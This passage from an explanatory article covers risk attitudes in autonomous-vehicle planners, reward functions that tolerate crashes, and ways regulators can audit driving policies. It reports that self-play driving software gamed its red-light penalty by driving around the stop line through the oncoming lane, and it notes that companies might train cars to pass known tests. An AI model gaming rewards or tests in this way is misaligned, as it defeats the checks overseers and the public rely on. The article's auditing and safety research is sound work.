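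The collective car accepted 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk than the egoistic one, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. In one scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the collective car waited. The collective car did not always drive more cautiously. It merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements and waited for a wider one when they couldn't.

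The altruistic planner produced the highest overall risk. It put its own car in considerable danger without making other people consistently much safer than the collective planner did. This result is more informative than the collective planner's success, because the researchers ranked the planners by the same average that the collective planner tries to minimise.

The percentages are reductions in calculated risk, not in injuries. Other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car. Still, the results suggest that a planner can protect other people while adding fairly little risk for passengers. The EU regulation's ban on favouring the people inside the vehicle already seems to rule out a purely egoistic planner.

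### Averages and worst cases

A planner also has to turn a range of possible outcomes into one number, using a formula that engineers call a risk measure. Suppose manoeuvre A has a 1 percent chance of causing a harm of 10, and manoeuvre B has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a harm of 900.

| Risk measure | A | B | Better manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.1 | 0.09 | B |
| Value at risk, 99.9 percent | 10 | 0 | B |
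| Average over the worst 1 percent of outcomes | 10 | 9 | B |
| Average over the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes | 10 | 90 | A |
| Worst case | 10 | 900 | A |

Value at risk is the level of harm that the outcome will not exceed with a given probability, here 99.9 percent. It doesn't reflect the severity of outcomes beyond that level, so it leaves out B's harm of 900. Conditional value at risk includes that harm because it averages over the worst outcomes. For the worst 0.1 percent, B's average is 90, because a tenth of those outcomes have a harm of 900 and the rest are harmless. By this measure, A is the better choice only when the average covers less than the worst 0.9 percent of outcomes.

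*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) shows the same effect in a driving example. A car travels at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) towards pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 metres ahead. It can keep its speed, slow down gently, brake to a stop, or keep its speed and move a metre sideways.

The chance that someone steps into the road is at least 0.1 percent whatever the car does. Slowing down gently raises it to 1 percent, because pedestrians may think the car is letting them cross. This makes a collision ten times as likely but reduces the impact speed to about 13 metres per second. Braking to a stop or moving sideways avoids a collision.

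Wongpiromsarn ranks the car's aims instead of adding them up. Avoiding pedestrians comes first and staying in the lane second. Keeping traffic moving and passenger comfort come after these, and neither outranks the other. Each aim has its own risk measure and a threshold below which any risk is acceptable. Lower aims matter only when choosing between paths that do equally well on the higher ones.

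| Rule for collisions with pedestrians | Best path |
|---|---|
| A chance of up to 0.1 percent is acceptable | Keep speed |
| Only a smaller chance is acceptable | Brake to a stop, or move sideways if the lane rule allows a metre |
| Any chance is acceptable if the impact would be slower than 14 metres per second | Slow down gently |

The last rule selects the path with the highest chance of hitting someone, even though limiting the worst case sounds cautious. A regulator who required cars to "limit the worst possible harm" could get this result by accident.

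Ranking the aims makes a decision easier to explain, because a company can point to the rule that decided it. It also prevents a large gain in comfort from outweighing a collision risk above the threshold. The thresholds replace the weights used in the Munich planner, but somebody still has to choose them.

### One manoeuvre or the whole fleet

A risk attitude that seems reasonable for one driver may look much worse when a company copies it into thousands of cars. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, 0.002 rather than 0.003, but many careful people would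 stay in the lane to rule out killing two. Thoma considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral.

Now suppose a designer has to make 100,000 such choices at once. Staying in the lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, with about a 0.7 percent chance that changing lanes kills more than 250. Refusing to change lanes means accepting about 100 extra deaths to avoid a danger that almost disappears when the choices are taken together.

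Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whether the car acts for its user or for the designer or regulator, who decides for every car. If it acts for its user, it should perhaps be as averse to risk as a thoughtful driver might be. If it acts for the designer or regulator, it should minimise average harm. It cannot do both when they require different manoeuvres.

The argument for letting users choose the risk attitude is that reasonable people disagree about risk, and a company or government that imposes one attitude takes over decisions that drivers used to make. Some writers would therefore give each owner a setting to adjust. But every owner might then choose a selfish setting, even if they would all prefer that everyone chose a considerate one. Pedestrians would have no say in the setting. Thoma (2021) suggests in *How should artificial agents make risky choices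 on our behalf* that the right answer may vary from context to context.

For robotaxis, the fleet-wide view seems more convincing, because the passenger neither owns the car nor controls its software, and the company makes the choice for every car at once. But the argument is weaker for small fleets. If a fleet faces Thoma's choice only 1,000 times, changing lanes has roughly a 1 in 4 chance of killing more people than staying in the lane.

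A limit on the risk of each manoeuvre doesn't determine the harm a fleet causes either. Suppose the invented fleet makes a billion manoeuvres a year and may take a 1 in a million risk of serious injury on each. If one manoeuvre in a thousand reaches the limit and the others carry no risk, the fleet causes one serious injury a year. If every manoeuvre reaches the limit, it causes 1,000.

### When the probabilities are wrong

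Thoma's calculation assumes that the choices are independent and that the probabilities are right, but cars that share software also share its mistakes. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the software underestimates the danger of changing lanes, and that the true chance of a crash is then 0.4 percent instead of 0.1 percent. In that case, changing lanes 100,000 times would kill about 800 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 800 = 260, which is still below 300. But the designer now faces a 1 in 10 chance of about 800 deaths, and repeating the choice does not reduce that chance because every car has the same error.

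A designer could reasonably reject that gamble for the same reason someone might prefer version A of the hypothetical driving software, which cannot kill 100 people at once. Thoma's argument is therefore an argument against caution in individual manoeuvres, but it is compatible with caution about errors that affect the whole fleet.

Small errors can also change the ranking of individual paths. Manoeuvre B has a lower average harm than A if its chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000, but a higher average harm if the chance is more than 1 in 9,000. No planner is likely to estimate such a probability that precisely. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that their prediction model, which its developers had trained for the same collection of traffic scenarios, often gave overconfident and physically impossible forecasts. They replaced those forecasts with the assumption that the vehicle would keep its speed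 and rate of turn. The Munich planner's probabilities covered only uncertainty about where other road users would go, not errors in detecting them, so a planner like it would not account for a person its sensors had missed.

### What the three tests settle

The value of a statistical life (VSL) comes closest to setting a weight for risk. Goodall cites figures that make a minute of one passenger's time worth 22 cents, so a planner using them would accept a 1 in 42 million chance of killing someone to save that minute. If the invented fleet made this trade once an hour over its 4 million hours of driving a year, it would cause about 0.09 extra deaths a year, nearly as many as the sensor upgrade would prevent.

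Goodall warns against using the value of a statistical life (VSL) where death is fairly certain, because people will pay far more to rescue trapped miners than to prevent the same number of deaths through small reductions in risk. He suggests making the value of a life rise steeply with the probability of death, which would also depart from minimising average harm.

The Australian duty would put more weight on safety. If a court counted lost time as a cost, a disproportion factor of 10 would reduce the acceptable chance of a death to about 1 in 420 million for each minute saved. The factor is uncertain, so the duty gives a range of acceptable risk rather than a single value.

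A requirement for a positive risk balance allows any combination of weights, as long as the fleet causes less harm than human drivers. Even an egoistic planner can pass if it is good at avoiding crashes.

| Planner setting | ALARP | Positive risk balance | VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety against travel time | Favours safety by a disputed factor | Not fixed | Fixed |
| One person's risk against another's | Not fixed | Not fixed, unless a regulator bans risk transfer | Equal value for each life |
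| Average harm or worst cases | Not fixed | Usually average | Average |
| Maximum risk per manoeuvre | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |

A regulator could try to derive a limit for each manoeuvre from Britain's limit on risk to the public, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. A pedestrian who meets 10,000 robotaxis a year could then face an average risk of at most 1 in 100 million per encounter. For someone who meets 100 a year, the limit would be 1 in a million per encounter, but the car can't distinguish between the two pedestrians.

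### Policies learned from data

All of this assumes that the software contains weights somebody can set. An end-to-end AI model may have no harm value for hitting a pedestrian. If it learns by imitating human drivers, it picks up the attitude to risk in their driving. If it learns from rewards in simulation, engineers choose the reward values, but the model may behave differently in situations its training did not cover.

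One remedy is to have the learned model propose several paths and let explicit rules choose among them. Wongpiromsarn's method can rank paths regardless of how they were produced. But the rules can choose only from the paths the model proposes, and they need probabilities, which may come from another learned model, as they did in Munich. Without such rules, anyone who wants to know the model's risk attitude has to infer it from how the car drives.

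## Auditing the risk a driving policy accepts

An end-to-end model may contain no weights that an outsider can read. But if it learned by reinforcement learning, its developers had to write down something similar, called a reward function. This rule sets how many points the software earns or loses for what happens as it drives in a simulator, and the software gradually changes its behaviour to earn more.

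*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to calculate how much danger a reward function tolerates. The researchers reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, studied ten closely, and could do the calculation for nine of those.

### The point of indifference

The method compares three outcomes, in which a car reaches its destination, crashes halfway there, or stays parked. Almost everyone would rank staying parked above crashing and below arriving safely. If the points follow that order, there is some chance of a crash, *c*, at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average:

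points for staying parked = (1 − *c*) × points for success + *c* × points for a crash

Suppose success earns 100 points, a crash loses 1,000 and staying parked earns nothing. Then *c* is 100/1,100, or 9.1 percent, which is one crash in 11 trips. If each trip is 10 km long, the car breaks even at one crash per 110 km. (Knox and colleagues count the crash trip as half a trip, which gives 105 km.)

The developer would have to raise the penalty to about 10 million points for the break-even point to be one crash per million kilometres, or one per 100,000 trips.

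### A crash every kilometre

Seven of the nine reward functions gave more points for crashing halfway along a route than for staying parked. One, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. A crash halfway along a 1 km route scored about 501 points, and staying parked scored zero.

The other two functions ranked the outcomes correctly but still tolerated very frequent crashes.

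| | LeTS-Drive (40 m route) | Crossing a junction (20 m route) |
|---|---|---|
| Points for success | −31 | 0.8 |
| Points for staying parked | −120 | −1 |
| Points for a crash | −2,342 | −10.1 |
| Crash chance at break-even | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Distance per crash | 1.02 km | 0.11 km |

(The paper prints −516 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but its result matches −2,342.)

Both functions penalise time, so a car that stays parked loses points. LeTS-Drive deducts one point per second, up to a limit of two minutes. A four-minute limit would have raised the break-even crash chance from 3.8 to 9 percent, although few engineers would think of a time limit as a decision about risk.

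Knox and colleagues compared these figures with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, whom they assumed to crash 37 times as often as sober ones. Even under the strictest reward function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would have scored better by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, which the researchers said nobody should judge by real-world standards.

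A low crash penalty is useful early in training, when the software crashes constantly and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that software trained with only a crash penalty drove at close to zero speed. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. But all eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had simply adjusted the rewards until the car drove acceptably.

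These were research projects from several years ago and don't show what robotaxi companies use. Lenient penalties still appear in recent research, though. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds and gives −5 for any stretch with a collision or a clear departure from the road. If its progress score runs from 0 to 1, a perfect stretch earns about 27 points, so a car could crash or clearly leave the road in 85 percent of stretches before standing still scored better.

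Knox and colleagues also suggest measuring rewards in money, using the value of a statistical life (VSL). This would put crashes and travel time on the same scale, but driving could still break even at a surprisingly high death rate. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 more to the passenger than it costs, and a death costs $14 million, driving breaks even at one death per 7 million km. The rate Koopman and Widen cite for American drivers is about one death per 119 million km.

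### Why the reward does not reveal the driving

The break-even point is the crash rate at which driving earns as many points as staying parked. Every crash in training loses points, so a car normally learns to crash much less often than that.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving software on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by having simulated cars drive among copies of themselves. With the settings they used for testing, a car earned a quarter of a point for each waypoint, roughly every five seconds, and lost 2 points for a crash at 10 metres per second. Leaving aside smaller rewards and penalties, a car's gains and losses would cancel out if it crashed once every 40 seconds, or every 400 metres at that speed. But the model that collided less often, of the two they tested, had only 16 collisions with vehicles or pedestrians across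 three sets of test routes, each driven three times.

The same software exploited a loophole in its penalty for running red lights. It lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the simulated line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. An auditor who read the reward function would have seen the penalty and might have been reassured.

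Training conditions also affect how safely a policy drives. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that, in training without human data, increasing the number of maps from 10 to 50,000 cut the share of simulated tests with an at-fault collision from 42.8 to 3.8 percent. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), the software learned to drive safely even with a crash penalty of zero, because other parts of the reward discouraged dangerous driving.

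The limit on risk may also be set outside the reward function. The reward function in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scored zero, driving would score higher on average as long as fewer than 62.5 percent of trips ended in such a collision. But the training method also sets a separate limit on the total risk to everyone on the road.

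A reward function is useful to an auditor mainly for spotting possible safety problems. If it gives a crash a higher score than staying parked, the developer should have to explain what else keeps the car safe.

### Testing the car from outside

An auditor can also test how a system drives without examining its reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan did this with Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026).

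Their first test resembles a driving exam with 14 skills. For the skill of handling cars that cut in, they varied the gap and the difference in speed, and graded each case by how hard human drivers brake in such situations. They ran every case three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of the cases where one crossed elsewhere.

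The second test is a drive through simulated traffic in which other vehicles make dangerous moves far more often than real drivers do. The researchers then correct for how rare those moves are on real roads. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware crashed once every 332 miles, compared with about once every 333,000 miles for the average human driver in Michigan.

Crashes alone are weak evidence of how much risk a driving policy accepts. A car that hits most people who cross away from a crosswalk is probably bad at handling that situation, rather than accepting the risk in exchange for a faster trip. The Michigan researchers therefore also graded driving from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative", using the distance the car kept and how long it waited. At crosswalks, the car stayed more than 8 metres from the pedestrian in 39 percent of 150 runs. In 93 percent of runs, it waited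 several seconds after the person had cleared its path, but in six runs it waited no more than a second.

These grades show how the car behaves around pedestrians, which a pass mark hides. They are much weaker evidence of how often it will hit one, because 150 runs without a collision rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only collision rates above about 2 percent.

Audit results also depend on which scenarios are tested. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) found that Highway Agent scored better than Apollo, another open-source system, when the tests included only low-risk scenarios, but not when they covered all levels of risk. A regulator therefore has to decide how much weight to give dangerous situations before it can rank the two systems. *ROVER* (2025), a method for regulators who cannot inspect a robot's software, keeps average and worst results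 separate. It can flag a robot that usually behaves well but occasionally fails very badly, even if its average score is good.

### Inferring the weights from speed and clearance

Suppose a robotaxi approaches a child standing at the kerb. Slowing down would delay the passenger by 2 seconds and lower the chance of seriously injuring the child from 3 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. If the car slows down, it is driving as though preventing a serious injury were worth at least 10 million seconds of travel time, or about 116 days. If it does not slow down, the implied value is lower. An auditor could narrow the range by repeating the test with the child nearer or farther away.

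The auditor could then compare the result with official figures. At $1.5 million for a serious injury and 22 cents for a minute of travel time, reducing the risk by this much is worth a delay of up to about 80 seconds. A driving policy that does not accept a 2-second delay for the same reduction gives safety less than a fortieth of its official value.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a driver is trying to maximise some reward, and searches for the weight on each part of that reward that best explains the observed driving. *HAD-Gen* (2025) first sorts human drivers by how closely they follow the car ahead and how soon they would hit it if neither changed speed, and then infers their weights. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses a vehicle's path to infer how it trades off safety, efficiency and comfort.

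Different attitudes can produce different driving, as Tolksdorf and colleagues' egoistic and collective planners showed at a T-junction. But the same behaviour can have many explanations. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show mathematically how much ambiguity remains under the usual assumptions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which the reward is higher for whatever the driver is more likely to do. Such a reward fits the driver's behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain the reasons for it. Most methods also assume that the driver cares only about averages, so they would miss any special aversion to disasters.

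In the example of the child, the auditor has to assume that the car's estimate of the danger is right. If the car overestimates the danger tenfold, slowing down implies a value of only 11.6 days of travel time for preventing an injury. A car that puts a high value on preventing injuries and one that overestimates the danger would drive identically until an update corrected the estimate. The second car might then stop slowing down.

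Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that an auditor can reduce the ambiguity by observing the car in many different situations. For many purposes, a regulator doesn't need to know the true weights. A car that passes children too fast is dangerous whether it gives their safety too little weight or underestimates the risk. The explanation matters when the regulator wants to predict what the car will do somewhere new or after an update.

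The recordings have to be accurate too. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared Waymo's public driving data with independent recordings of its robotaxis in Phoenix and found differences in how vehicles set off at junctions. An outsider who relied on the public data could therefore misjudge the driving policy's attitude to risk.

Regulators could also measure how dangerous the driving feels. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) used 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people to predict how risky a motorway manoeuvre seems to someone in the car. Such predictions could identify driving that alarms passengers, but pedestrians may judge the same manoeuvre differently, and perceived danger is only a rough guide to actual danger.

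### Replaying near misses

A near miss shows how much margin a car left when something went wrong. An auditor can recreate the recorded situation in a simulator, change it slightly and see whether the car still avoids a crash. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that looks for near misses in simulations that ended without a crash, then searches similar situations for failures. They warn that ignoring near misses can make a system seem safer than it is.

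*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) tests an automated vehicle in scenarios based on real crashes. It counts a result as a near-crash if the vehicle avoids a collision but comes within half a second of one.

A replay becomes less reliable once the car acts differently from the original driver. If the car brakes earlier, a cyclist behind it might swerve, but the recording contains only what the cyclist actually did. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) addresses part of this problem by examining what the car's camera would have recorded if the car had acted differently.

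Old recordings may also lack the situations that matter most for new software. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call these gaps "audit blind spots". They used recordings of human driving to estimate a new driving policy's safety score in a simulator, then added a few trials in situations the policy would often meet but the recordings rarely covered.

| Data used | Typical error (hundredths of a point) |
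|---|---|
| 500 recordings | 4.03 |
| 1,000 recordings | 3.82 |
| 2,000 recordings | 3.77 |
| 1,000 recordings and 50 ordinary trials of the new policy | 2.34 |
| 1,000 recordings and 50 targeted trials | 1.13 |

Doubling the recordings from 1,000 to 2,000 barely reduced the error, while 50 targeted trials cut it by 70 percent. However, the auditor must know how likely the policy is to take each action in each situation, information the company would have to disclose. The method also estimates an average score, so it wouldn't reveal a rare fault like the one in version B of the hypothetical driving software. The researchers list the worst outcomes as future work.

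### Comparing software versions

An auditor can check whether an update made a car less cautious without knowing how cautious the car should be. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) searches for situations in which two versions respond differently to the same change. For example, a car should slow down for a pedestrian when visibility falls. If the old version slows down and the new one does not, the difference is worth investigating.

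The 2025 scenario study that ranked Apollo against other systems also compared three versions of Apollo. Scores improved with each version, and the gain from 7.0 to 8.0 was large, especially in turns.

This kind of comparison might have caught the school bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 release, but only if the tests included stopped school buses.

### What regulators can obtain

Each method needs a different kind of access.

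| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Indifference point | The full reward function, including time limits |
| Track test | A car and a test track |
| Simulated test | The software, or a company willing to connect it |
| Inferring weights | Precise recordings of the car and the people around it |
| Replaying near misses | Driving logs and the software |
| Comparing versions | Both versions of the software |

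European approval authorities can already run track tests and inspect a manufacturer's analysis. In the United States, NHTSA can demand extensive information once it suspects a defect. Its request to Waymo about school buses covered most of what an auditor would need to replay an incident. California can demand any information it needs to assess a vehicle's safety, which probably includes a reward function.

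Researchers and the public have much less access to a driving policy. Federal crash reports describe collisions but not how much room a car gives cyclists in normal driving. An earlier version of the Michigan work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), notes that companies have published some information about their testing, but the details are often inaccessible. Outsiders can film robotaxis on public streets and measure speeds and distances, but they cannot set up specific test situations, such as a child standing at the kerb.

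### Trade secrets, gaming and updates

Many of these tests don't require companies to publish their software, which they can reasonably object to doing. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla on the Michigan track using robot platforms that carried a dummy car and a dummy child. The only equipment they attached to the Tesla was a satellite positioning receiver. The car passed all ten cases, which covered two of the 14 skills. The test shows that an auditor can test a commercial car without seeing its code, though ten cases are far too few to show that the car is safe.

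Simulation is harder to do without exposing trade secrets because the simulator has to connect to the driving software. A company could run the software on its own computers and let the auditor supply the scenarios. The auditor would then have to verify that the company was testing the same version it uses on the road.

A company might also train its cars to pass a known test. The Michigan simulation makes this harder by changing the traffic on every lap. But the head of NHTSA wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether their vehicles comply, and secret or random scenarios conflict with that aim. A regulator could publish the range of scenarios and the pass mark, then draw new examples for each test. A car that fails 1 percent of scenarios would still have a 37 percent chance of passing all of 100 random ones, and a 5 percent chance of passing all of 300.

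Frequent software updates are a more serious difficulty. The simulated laps in Michigan took about 936 hours (39 days), even with several cloud computers. A company that updates its software every month would have released another version before the test finished. More computers would help, but Liu and colleagues had also simplified the task by telling Autoware exactly where every other vehicle was. A full audit would have to simulate what the cameras and laser scanners detect, particularly for end-to-end models. The researchers consider realistic simulation of both sensors and human drivers an unsolved problem.

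An auditor could save time by running a short comparison on every release and a full test only when the comparison shows a noticeable change in driving. But a fault that appears only in situations the comparison doesn't cover would reach the road before anyone had tested for it.
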